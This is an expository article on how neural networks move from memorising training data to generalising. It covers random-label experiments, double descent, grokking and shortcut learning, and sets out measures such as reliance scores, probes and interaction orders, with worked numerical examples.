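# How patterns in the input come to predict labels during neural network training, and how this produces generalisation

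## Memorising and generalising in large networks

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to give right answers for inputs that were not in its training data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Given an image or a row of symbols, it computes a score for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Large networks can also memorise, giving the right label for every training example while doing no better than guessing on other inputs. The same network can end up memorising or generalising, and some networks go from memorising to generalising within a single training run, but researchers disagree about why.

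### Training, capacity and weight decay

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's scores lie from the training labels, and gradient descent lowers that loss step by step. At each step it computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves the weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of training examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Adam, a common variant, also adapts the step size for each weight. The procedure does not use unseen examples.

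Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network labels correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for examples kept out of training. Error is the share it labels incorrectly. A network overfits when it keeps improving on the training set while getting worse on the test set.

Capacity is the range of functions that a network can represent under some setting of its weights. An overparameterised network has more weights than training examples. It can usually fit any labels at all, so perfect training accuracy leaves open which of many possible functions the training has found. The older statistical advice was to restrict the choice, either with a smaller network or with regularisation, meaning an addition to training that discourages complicated solutions. Weight decay is a common form of it. Every step also shrinks each weight by a small fraction of its current size:

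new weight = old weight − η × (slope + λ × old weight)

Here λ sets the strength of the pull. A weight stays large only if the loss keeps pushing it back up, so training favours small weights among solutions that fit the labels equally well.

### One table and several ways to fit it

A pattern is any link between input and label that a network can use, from a general rule to the stored label of one example. Division modulo 5 is a small case. It uses only the numbers 0 to 4, and x / y is the number that, when multiplied by y and then divided by 5, leaves remainder x. For example, 1 / 2 = 3, because 3 × 2 = 6, which leaves remainder 1. There are twenty such questions. The table below shows ten as training examples and hides the other ten.

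| x | x / 1 | x / 2 | x / 3 | x / 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ? | 0 | ? |
| 1 | ? | 3 | ? | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | ? | 4 | ? |
| 3 | ? | 4 | 1 | ? |
| 4 | 4 | ? | ? | 1 |

The rule of thumb "zero divided by anything is zero" fits the training labels in the top row but doesn't apply to the others. A network could reach 100% training accuracy by storing all ten answers, by learning the full rule of modular division, or by combining the rule of thumb with eight stored answers. Only accuracy on the hidden cells distinguishes these solutions. The full rule gets all ten right, the stored list with guessing gets about two, and the combination gets between three and four. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, found that a network training on the much larger table for division modulo 97 learns this rule of thumb early.

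### What random labels revealed

Much of the present debate goes back to an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The researchers replaced every training label with a random one and left the network and training settings unchanged. A version of the image classifier Inception, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels and 9.78% test accuracy, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random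 labels.

Weight count, architecture and optimiser were the same in both CIFAR-10 runs, so none of them alone can explain why one run generalised and the other did not. The experiment also rules out the explanation that trained networks are in effect much simpler than their weight count suggests. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that an effectively simple class of functions could not have fitted random labels, so training error would have stayed high. Regularisation does not support the older account either, since weight decay raised the Inception network's true-label test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%. In one case, though, weight decay did stop another image classifier, AlexNet, from fitting the random labels.

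Networks can memorise, but they do not necessarily do so on real data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network on real data and on noise, for a single epoch from each of 100 random starts, and counted how often it misclassified each example. On real data, it classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others wrongly nearly every time, whereas on noise the examples differed much less. If the network stored examples one by one, they should all be about equally hard, so the spread on real data suggests that it learned patterns that many examples share.

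Arpit and colleagues then corrupted between 20% and 80% of the training labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then declined as the network fitted the wrong labels. The learned function also became sharply more complex as the network moved from fitting real labels to fitting noise. Arpit and colleagues measured complexity as the share of images for which a very slight change to the pixels flips the predicted class. They concluded that networks learn simple, shared patterns before they memorise. The evidence for this order is stronger than the evidence that the patterns are simple, which rests on one measure of complexity. The study also left open why a network that can fit noise finds a generalising solution at all.

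Less was known about how memorising networks behave on images outside their training set. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained groups of 20 convolutional networks (the usual design for images) that differed only in their random starting weights. One group was trained on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, another on the same images with random labels, and the last on random pixels instead of the images. With true labels, the 20 networks largely agreed on unseen images. With random labels, they agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen ones they became more and more confident while disagreeing more and more with each other. Random pixels widened the gap. If memorising meant copying the label of the most similar training image, and all 20 networks measured similarity the same way, they would have agreed on new images too. *Neural Network Memorization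 Dissection* (2019) had similarly found that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

Attri and Guth also timed the memorising. If a network stored each example independently, the number of times it had to see an example would not depend on how many others were in the set. In fact the number fell as the data set grew. Their fitted curve for the epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy is

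t₉₅ = a + b / n

where n is the number of training examples. With a fixed batch size, b was close to 75,000 whatever the labels, while a was about 10 for true labels, 35 for random labels and 29 for random pixels. For random labels this works out at nearly 60 passes through a set of 3,125 images and about 36 through the full 50,000.

Although the number of epochs fell, the total number of weight updates still rose roughly tenfold, because a pass through the full set contains 463 updates against 29 for the smallest set. When Attri and Guth enlarged the batches and the learning rate to hold updates per epoch steady, the fall in epochs persisted for random labels but disappeared for the larger random-pixel sets. They ran each setting only once. Arpit and colleagues had found instead that larger data sets took more epochs to reach perfect training accuracy, with the steepest increase when the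 data contained noise. The two studies differ in architecture and accuracy threshold, among other things, and nobody has yet reconciled them. At the least, the speed of memorising seems to depend on the data set and the training procedure as well as on the network.

### Two improvements that come late

Arpit and colleagues' result suggests that when some training labels are wrong, test error falls to a minimum and then rises, so one should stop training early. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that test error can fall again if training continues. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 after giving 20% of the training images a random wrong label. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 and no weight decay, and trained for up to 4,000 epochs, far longer than usual. Test error fell, rose to a peak around the point where the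 network had fitted nearly all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and then fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. In medium-sized networks, test error only fell and then rose, and in very small ones it kept falling.

The name comes from a related effect of model size, in which test error peaks when a model is barely large enough to fit its data and falls again for larger models. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces that effect back three decades before its revival in 2019 and shows it in linear models too. The version over training time depends heavily on label noise. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) repeated the ResNet18 experiment with ten random seeds per setting and saw no second descent when fewer than about 2.5% of the labels were wrong. At 10% the second descent was clear, but test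 error was still lower at the first minimum than at the second. Nakkiran and colleagues had a case at the same noise level in which test error was lower at the end of training, so whether longer training helps depends on details of the run.

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained a seven-layer network on images, 30% of them wrongly labelled, and tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. Up to epoch 100, the network fitted only the correct labels. From then until about epoch 7,000, it also fitted the wrong ones, and test loss rose. Test loss then fell until training stopped at epoch 100,000, even though the network still reproduced the wrong labels. Two smaller networks also fitted the correct labels first, but their test loss did not fall a second time.

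Grokking is a more extreme delay, and it occurs without any wrong labels. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on half of the 9,312 entries in a table of division modulo 97. The inputs represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in them indicated that 5 comes after 4. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table stayed near chance, about 1%, until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

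Power and colleagues ran that example without weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin. They used weight decay in most of their other runs, and it more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other changes they tried. On a different table, for combining permutations of five objects, they varied the share of entries in the training set. When that share was around 25 to 30%, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%, while the time to fit the training set hardly changed. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rose nearly together. For one formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the step limit, even when trained on 95% of the table.

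Later papers have reproduced the effect, including *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) for addition modulo 97. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which used networks of about 12,000 weights, accuracy jumped anywhere between epoch 320 and epoch 760, depending on the random seed.

In both double descent and grokking, test performance improves after the network has fitted nearly all its training labels. The network is already useful before it overfits in double descent, but in grokking it is close to useless until late in the run.

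Researchers have proposed four explanations. The learning-speed explanation is that networks learn quick rules of thumb, overfitting patterns and slower general rules at different rates, and test accuracy recovers when the slow rules prevail. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) developed this view for double descent, and Davies and colleagues extended it to grokking. The weight-decay explanation is that a general rule needs smaller weights than a store of examples to fit the same labels, so the constant pull towards small weights eventually moves the network from stored examples to the general rule. Some researchers argue that the network first fits the labels using whatever features, or properties computed from the input, its random starting weights supply, and generalises only once training has changed those features. The fourth explanation is that an easy pattern,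 sometimes a shortcut that fails on new data, blocks a harder and more reliable one by removing most of the training error that would otherwise have driven the network to learn it.

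## Measuring how well a pattern predicts the label and how much the network uses it

All four explanations make claims about which patterns a network uses at a given point in training. Accuracy curves cannot settle these claims, because a classifier that correctly labels photographs of ducks may be responding to the birds or to the water around them. Three quantities help distinguish these cases. Predictivity, a property of the data, is the share of examples whose label a feature predicts correctly. Availability is how easily a given network can extract and use the feature. Reliance is how much the network's outputs depend on that feature rather than others. A highly predictive feature may be hard to extract, and a network may extract a feature without relying on it.

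### Setting predictivity and availability separately

To vary the two independently, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data sets. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a core feature z_c and a potential shortcut z_s. Each number follows a bell curve centred on some value μ when the label is +1 and on −μ when it is −1. The best guess from one feature alone is therefore its sign, and the feature's predictivity is

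ρ = Pr(y = sign(z))

Moving the two bell curves further apart raises ρ. Hermann and colleagues fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and set the shortcut's between chance and 0.9.

The network never receives the two hidden numbers themselves. Its input x is a list of 100 numbers that mixes them:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions in the 100-dimensional input space, and α_s and α_c set how much each feature is amplified. Doubling α_s makes the shortcut vary twice as much from input to input but leaves its predictivity unchanged. A strongly amplified feature represents one that has a large range or recurs in many places, such as a background that fills most of a photograph. The other way to change availability is nesting, which passes a feature's part of the input through one or more layers of a random network before it enters the mixture. These layers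 scramble the feature without destroying it, so the network being trained has to undo more steps to recover it.

### Reliance in numbers

Suppose the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, and they tend to be wrong on the same examples (Hermann and colleagues set the features' correlation within each class to 0.6). In a training set of 3,200 examples, the core feature gives the right label for about 2,880 and the shortcut for about 2,720. The best possible classifier uses both, because the shortcut adds a little information when the core feature is close to zero, but its accuracy is only about 90.7%, compared with 90% for the core feature alone.

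In most of the training data the two features agree, so high accuracy there does not reveal which one a network follows. Hermann and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on 900 inputs, spread over an even grid of values for the two features, so that the features conflict in half of them. They defined reliance on the shortcut as

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ × sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ × sign(z_c)| )

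where n is the number of test inputs, the sums run over all of them, and ŷ is 1 if the network gives the positive label and 0 if it gives the negative one. The result is +1 for a network that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core feature, and 0 for one that follows both equally. The table compares an invented network with the best possible classifier for these settings.

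| Shortcut | Core feature | Inputs | Network gives positive label | Best classifier gives positive label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| + | − | 225 | 135 | 35 |
| − | + | 225 | 90 | 190 |
| − | − | 225 | 0 | 0 |

For the network, the shortcut sum is 225 + 135 − 90 = 270 and the core sum is 225 − 135 + 90 = 180, so its reliance is (2/900) × (270 − 180) = 0.2. For the best classifier the sums are 70 and 380, and its reliance is −0.69. The shortcut bias is the difference between the two:

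bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

Here it is 0.89. Some reliance on a shortcut is statistically justified, so subtracting the best classifier's reliance leaves only the excess that needs another explanation.

### When availability overrides predictivity

Hermann and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on data of this kind. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied too much on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one of the paper's examples, the bias was 0.53. Nesting had a similar effect. When both features were equally amplified, the networks relied too heavily on the one that had passed through fewer random layers.

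The bias also depended on the network's depth and nonlinearity. With the shortcut amplified 64 times as strongly as the core feature and a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks showed more bias on the same data. Networks whose layers had no nonlinear step, and so could not compute curved functions, were relatively unbiased. A single hidden layer of ReLU units, which apply such a step by passing positive values on and setting negative ones to zero, was enough to produce a clear bias.

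A mathematical analysis in the same paper points the same way. It approximates a very wide network by a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called a neural tangent kernel, and works out how strongly the learned function responds to rescaling each feature. In a linear network the two responses are always equal. In a ReLU network, the response to the shortcut is the larger one whenever

α_s μ_s > α_c μ_c

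so amplification can make up for lower predictivity. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, μ is about 1.04 for the shortcut and 1.28 for the core feature, and the balance tips once the shortcut is 1.24 times as amplified. That figure concerns only the direction of the bias. The analysis covers networks with two layers and tightly clustered data, it replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler curve, and the two responses first differ in the ninth derivative, so the effect near the tipping point could be tiny.

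The same bias appears in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and ResNet18 relied too much on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. They then used Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The kind of bird had a predictivity of 0.99. As the researchers raised the background's predictivity, accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed dropped steeply, much further than it would for the best classifier. They concluded that the background is more available than the bird. That inference alone is circular, because it uses the network's reliance on the background as evidence of the availability that is supposed to explain it. Changing the images gave stronger evidence. Networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, cut out patches of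 background or removed the background's colour.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, had earlier compared equally predictive features by training networks on images of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. At test time they recombined the features so that each indicated a different label. Three very different network designs all relied mainly on colour, and two of them followed it almost every time. When the researchers removed colour from the set of predictive features, the networks relied mainly on size instead.

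They repeated the test on photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age each predicted the label. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, then on age. But none of the three fully accounted for the networks' accuracy on faces where all three indicated the same label, which suggests that the networks were also using something that nobody had labelled. Any measure of reliance covers only the features that a researcher thought to vary.

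These experiments measured reliance after training. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a science of AI has to explain how a behaviour develops, and that studying finished models is not enough. For example, they cite Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who found that a smooth overall loss curve can hide sudden gains in particular skills, which become visible when the loss is split by type of example. Researchers can study development by applying several measures to checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Some measures are specific to one theory or task, such as the predictiveness curve in Davies and colleagues' model, the progress measures used for grokking, and comparisons with the time a network needs to fit random labels. The four below are more general.

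### How much of the performance a linear classifier explains

A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two labels based on whether the total is above or below a threshold. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues measured how much of a network's success such a classifier could account for at each stage of training.

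Their measure uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the true label, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's answer. With two equally common labels, I(F; Y) runs from 0 bits for a network that guesses to 1 bit for a network that is always right. The quantity I(F; Y | L) is what the network's answer adds for someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer. The part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains is then

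μ(F; L) = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

(Here μ does not denote a mean.) Two equally accurate classifiers can overlap a lot or a little. Suppose that the network and the linear classifier are each right 75% of the time, so each provides 0.19 bits of information about the label. If they always give the same answer, the linear classifier explains all 0.19 bits of the network's performance. If their mistakes are unrelated, it explains about 0.05 bits, or 24%.

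Nakkiran and colleagues applied the measure to four two-label tasks, including distinguishing the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 and animals from objects in CIFAR-10. They trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and no weight decay, and repeated every run ten times. At first, the linear classifier explained nearly everything the network got right. Once the network had matched the linear classifier's accuracy, the explained part levelled off while the network kept improving.

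When the network and the linear classifier were equally accurate, the linear classifier explained 79% of the network's performance on digits and 80% on one of the CIFAR-10 tasks. For comparison, an equally accurate classifier that made its mistakes at random explained 52% on digits and 31% on the CIFAR-10 task. Much of the overlap on digits therefore arises because two accurate classifiers must often agree, so the CIFAR-10 result is better evidence that early learning is close to linear.

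The same approach works with simple nonlinear classifiers. For an 18-layer network on another CIFAR-10 task, small convolutional networks with two, four and six layers explained 68% to 72% of its performance at the corresponding points, compared with 20% to 40% for equally accurate random ones. The part explained by each small network levelled off in turn, although the stages were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks.

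In all these tasks, the explained part stayed level even after the network had fitted every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this can happen in a small model. One input value equals the label except in a fraction p of examples, where it has the opposite sign. Each example also has a value of its own that a classifier could use to memorise it, and there are far more input values than examples. If a linear classifier starts from suitably small weights, it memorises the exceptions and still learns the general rule. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training set and 1 − p on new data, the highest the shared value allows.

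However, the starting point of training can affect accuracy on new data. In a separate illustration, two starting points both had 88% training accuracy on data with 10% label noise. One came from 100 ordinary training steps, and the other from fitting the training data together with many randomly labelled points. Further training from the second starting point fitted the training set but did not improve accuracy on new data.

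The measure compares answers only on inputs like those in the data set, so it can miss differences elsewhere. Nakkiran and colleagues show a network whose answers closely match a linear classifier's on the data, even though its decision boundary twists sharply in regions away from the data. The score also depends on which simple classifier is chosen. For one CIFAR-10 task, many linear classifiers did equally well, so the researchers fitted theirs to the network's own answers, which favours agreement. A linear classifier may combine thousands of pixels, so a high score indicates that the network's answers are simple but does not identify the feature behind them.

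### Decoding features that the network may not use

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal values to test whether those values contain a given feature. In the version most relevant here, they freeze every layer except the last, which they retrain to output the feature. If the retrained layer predicts the feature accurately, the feature can be decoded from the layers below.

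In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) used such probes on inputs made of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the label was the product of ten chosen values, and this product was the core feature. Such a function is called parity, and it is hard to learn because changing any one of the ten values flips the answer. The spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in training but does not determine it, was the product of four other values. It matched the label in a share λ of examples, so λ is its predictivity.

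At each checkpoint, they measured how much the network used each feature by checking how closely its answers followed that feature on data in which the two features were unrelated. They then retrained the last layer on balanced data to output the feature and measured the match again, to see how well a new last layer could extract it.

With λ = 0.9, the network's answers first followed the spurious feature and later switched to the core feature. The spurious feature remained decodable long after the switch, even when the researchers added regularisation. With λ around 0.6, the spurious feature became less decodable as the network learned the core feature. Whether a network keeps a feature therefore depends on how predictive the feature was, as well as on whether the network still needs it.

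Part of the reason lies in the loss. Suppose the network's score is the sum of a contribution of size γ_c from the core feature and one of size γ_s from the spurious feature. Averaged over the data, the loss that Qiu and colleagues analyse is

loss = −λ log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

where φ turns a score into a probability. The first term covers examples where the features agree and the second those where they conflict. With λ = 0.9 and no contribution from the core feature, the loss is lowest at γ_s = log 9, or about 2.2. As γ_c becomes large, the best value of γ_s falls towards half of that, about 1.1, and not to zero, because a little extra confidence still pays off in nine examples out of ten. If γ_c has reached 15, a contribution of 1.1 cannot change any label. The spurious feature is then decodable and still affects the network's confidence, but Hermann and colleagues'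 reliance score, which counts only labels, would not register it.

The gap also runs the other way, and is larger in that direction. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a photograph of a car or a truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of digit and vehicle the network handled worst.

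| Training method | Network as trained | Top half blacked out | Last layer retrained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.81% | 1.66% | 71.04% |
| Adam | 14.17% | 20.63% | 84.66% |

With stochastic gradient descent, the trained network was almost always wrong on its worst combination (first column). Its lower layers carried enough information about the vehicle for a new last layer to reach 71% (last column), so the vehicle was decodable even though the network barely used it. Either column alone would therefore give a misleading answer to whether the network had learned to recognise vehicles. The middle column is harder to interpret, because a network that gives the same answer to every image with a blank top half would score zero on one of the two classes, whatever it had learned about vehicles.

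Retraining the last layer works by changing how much weight it gives to features the network has already learned. Qiu and colleagues found that some units in their networks mostly carried the spurious feature and others the core feature, and that retraining shifted weight from the spurious units to the core ones. But the new last layer also learns from balanced data, in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, and the original network never had that information. A probe score therefore measures what a different last layer could do with better data.

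The choice of optimiser also affects the result. On a related task with a core feature of eight values and a spurious feature of one, Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks with stochastic gradient descent and decoded the spurious feature with a correlation of 0.78 and the core feature with a correlation of 0.51. After training with Adam, the correlations were 0.36 for the spurious feature and 0.87 for the core feature. Qiu and colleagues also used stochastic gradient descent, so the optimiser may partly explain the persistence they saw.

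Probes need a baseline too, because some features can be decoded before any training. According to Hermann and colleagues, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that when two image features were equally predictive, networks typically came to represent the one that was easier to decode from their random starting weights. How well a feature can be decoded before training is a clue to its availability, and only a rise above that level is evidence that the network has learned it. A failed probe doesn't show that a feature is absent, because the network may represent it in a form that a single linear layer cannot read.

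### Data that keep only simple statistics

Another approach is to change the test data instead of the network. The simplest statistics of a set of images are the average brightness and colour at each pixel. Covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, are more complex, and statistics that involve three or more pixels at once are more complex still. If a network has so far learned only averages and covariances, it should do well on artificial images that preserve only those statistics.

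Refinetti and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a series of synthetic data sets that approximated real images more and more closely. Early in training, these networks did about as well on real images as networks trained on real images. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks on real images and tested checkpoints on synthetic ones. This tests more directly what ordinary training produces.

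In the first of two tests, called grafting, they altered images of one class just enough to give them the simple statistics of another. A photograph of a Pekinese dog with the pixel statistics of goldfish still looks like a dog with slightly redder fur, but a network that uses only those statistics should classify it as a goldfish. In the second test, called deleting, they generated images that matched a class's averages and covariances but were otherwise as random as possible. The images generated for CIFAR-10 look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs, but a network that uses only averages and covariances should still classify them correctly.

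Networks met both conditions early in training and later stopped doing so. When Belrose and colleagues edited images so that only their individual-pixel statistics matched another class, networks tended to classify them as that class between roughly step 16 and step 4,096, most often around step 512. Loss on the synthetic images fell and then rose again as the networks became sensitive to more complex statistics.

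The reason they suggest for this order comes from writing the network's average loss as a sum of terms, one for each order of statistic. With a single input value whose average is m, and with L standing for the loss as a function of that value, the sum begins

average loss = L(m) + ½ L″(m) × variance + ⅙ L‴(m) × third moment + …

The third moment measures how lopsided the values are. The factors ½, ⅙, 1/24 and so on shrink quickly, so the simple statistics should account for most of the loss at the start of training, and reducing the loss means using them first. Belrose and colleagues offer this argument as a motivation, not a proof. It assumes that the derivatives L″, L‴ and higher are not too large in an untrained network.

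Their finding is compatible with that of Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that networks retain what the linear classifier learns. Nakkiran and colleagues' result concerns real test images, while the synthetic images share only some of the statistics of real ones. A network can keep giving the same answers as a linear classifier on real photographs and still fail on coloured noise, because the noise lacks the additional features the network now uses. Failure on the synthetic images therefore doesn't show that the network has stopped using averages and covariances.

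Good performance on simple text can be misleading too, because it may come from a more complex ability. Belrose and colleagues also tested language models on artificial text that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words) or of adjacent pairs. Loss on this text fell, rose, and then fell to a new low late in training. The second fall happened because the models had learned to work out the text's statistics from earlier parts of the same passage, an ability called in-context learning.

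### Interactions between parts of an input

The last measure breaks a single output down into contributions from groups of input parts. Let v be the network's score for the correct label. Researchers divide an image into patches, or a sentence into words, and hide some of the parts by replacing them with neutral values. The interaction of a set S of parts is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(only the parts in T visible)

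where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of parts in S. Game theorists know the formula as the Harsanyi dividend. Suppose a network's score for "dog" is 0 with everything hidden, 1 with only the nose visible, 0.5 with only the tongue visible and 4 with both. The interaction between nose and tongue is 4 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 2.5, the part of the score that needs both of them. The number of parts in the set is the interaction's order, here two. The studies below also separate out effects that appear when any one of several parts is visible, and they ignore interactions below a certain strength.

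*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tracked interactions through training in seven networks and six data sets of images, text and three-dimensional shapes. Untrained networks had mostly medium-order interactions. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions faded and low-order ones grew. In the second, the networks learned interactions of increasingly high order. Soon after the second phase began, the gap between training loss and test loss widened rapidly.

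The researchers treat this as the start of overfitting, partly because they compared interactions from training and test examples and found that high-order interactions generalised less well than low-order ones. Test accuracy was still rising in the second phase, though, so networks were learning useful and overfitting patterns at the same time. This agrees with the order that Arpit and colleagues inferred from noisy labels, with shared patterns learned first and examples memorised later, but here the effect did not require wrong labels.

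*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives the second phase mathematically. An interaction of order k adds and subtracts 2^k network outputs. If each output contains independent noise with variance σ², the noise in the interaction has variance 2^k σ², which is 4σ² for order two and 256σ² for order eight. The paper treats training as a process that gradually reduces noise in the network's weights. While the noise is strong, the best fit to the data suppresses high-order interactions. As the noise weakens, they reappear, starting with the lower orders.

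The theoretical curves match the measured ones well, but Ren and colleagues take the final set of interactions from the fully trained network and choose the noise level for each epoch that gives the best fit, which makes the match a weaker test of the theory. Given that final set, the theory explains the order in which interactions appear, but it does not predict how long each phase lasts or whether the final network will generalise.

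The measure also has practical limits. Ten parts already give 1,024 combinations to test, so for images the studies use ten randomly chosen patches, and partly hidden images are unlike anything in the training set. High order also does not imply overfitting, which matters more for studying the move from memorising to generalising. The ten-value parity in Qiu and colleagues' experiment needs all ten values at once, yet it generalises perfectly. In the table of division modulo 5, the rule of thumb for zero depends only on x, so it has order one. The full rule and a stored answer for a single cell both depend on x and y, so both have order two. Order can therefore distinguish the rule of thumb from the other patterns, but not a network that has learned to divide from one that has memorised the table.

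## Patterns learned at different speeds, and test error that falls twice

Supporters of the learning-speed explanation argue that gradient descent learns some patterns many times faster than others, and that each pattern has its own curve of test error. The curve falls while the network learns a real link between input and label, and it can rise again if the network then fits noise through the same pattern. The measured test error is the sum of these curves. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) attributes the second descent to slow features that start to fit while fast ones are overfitting. Heckel and Yilmaz describe the same effect as the sum of several bias-variance tradeoffs, where bias is error from what a model has not learned and variance is error from the accidents of its training set.

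### Where the speeds come from

Linear regression is simple enough for the separate curves to have a formula. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of the input values, with weight θ_i on value x_i. Heckel and Yilmaz assume that the labels come from a model of the same form, with true weights θ*_i, plus random noise of variance σ². The input values are independent with mean zero, and x_i has variance v_i. The n training examples far outnumber the values in each input, and every weight starts at zero.

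The slope of the squared error with respect to θ_i depends on the average of x_i times the model's error. The part of the error that comes from θ_i is itself x_i times the gap between the weight and its target. Multiplying the two gives x_i² times the gap, and x_i² averages v_i. Each step therefore closes a share ηv_i of the gap, where η is the learning rate. After t small steps, the share still open is

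(1 − ηv_i)^t ≈ exp(−s_i t), with speed s_i = ηv_i

An input value with ten times the range has 100 times the variance, so gradient descent learns its weight 100 times faster.

The target is slightly off. In a finite training set, x_i and the label noise correlate a little by chance, which moves the target from θ*_i to θ*_i + ε_i. The average square of ε_i is σ²/(n v_i). At time t the weight is

θ_i(t) = (1 − exp(−s_i t)) × (θ*_i + ε_i)

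To find what this weight adds to the test error, subtract it from θ*_i, square the difference, multiply by v_i and average over the noise:

U_i(t) = v_i θ*_i² exp(−2s_i t) + (σ²/n) × (1 − exp(−s_i t))²

The first term is signal the model has not yet learned, and the second is noise it has already fitted. The total test error is the sum of the U_i, plus a constant σ² for the noise in the test labels. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that the real error stays close to this sum when examples far outnumber input values. In their simulations with 700 input values, the formula's values were slightly too low, but its curve had the right shape.

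### A fast group and a slow group

Suppose the input values form two groups, one of which gradient descent learns 100 times faster. Each group carries a signal of 1. Fitted noise eventually adds 0.5 to the test error through the fast group and 0.1 through the slow one. That would happen if every input value contributed the same noise and the fast group had five times as many of them. With time measured so that the fast speed is 1, and without the constant, the test error is

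exp(−2t) + 0.5 × (1 − exp(−t))² + exp(−0.02t) + 0.1 × (1 − exp(−0.01t))²

| Time | Error from fast group | Error from slow group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 3.9 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 240 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| End of training | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

At time 1.2, the model has learned most of the fast signal and almost none of the slow one. By time 3.9, it has fitted nearly all the noise it will ever fit through the fast group, and the total test error has risen. The later fall comes entirely from the slow group, because the error from the fast group never comes back down. The model has a lower test error at time 240 than at time 1.2, even though it has fitted more noise.

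A bump appears only if, at some moment, the fast group's error rises faster than the slow group's error falls. Let N be the noise in the fast group and r the slow speed divided by the fast one. The steepest rise is N²/(2(1 + N)) and the steepest fall is 2r, so a bump is certain whenever

N² / (1 + N) > 4r

In the example, the left side is 0.17 and the right side is 0.04. Calculating the curves directly gives the exact cut-offs. The bump disappears if the fast noise drops below about 0.21, or if the fast group is less than about 20 times as fast as the slow one. If the fast noise is above about 1.5, the bump remains but the second minimum is higher than the first, so it is better to stop early.

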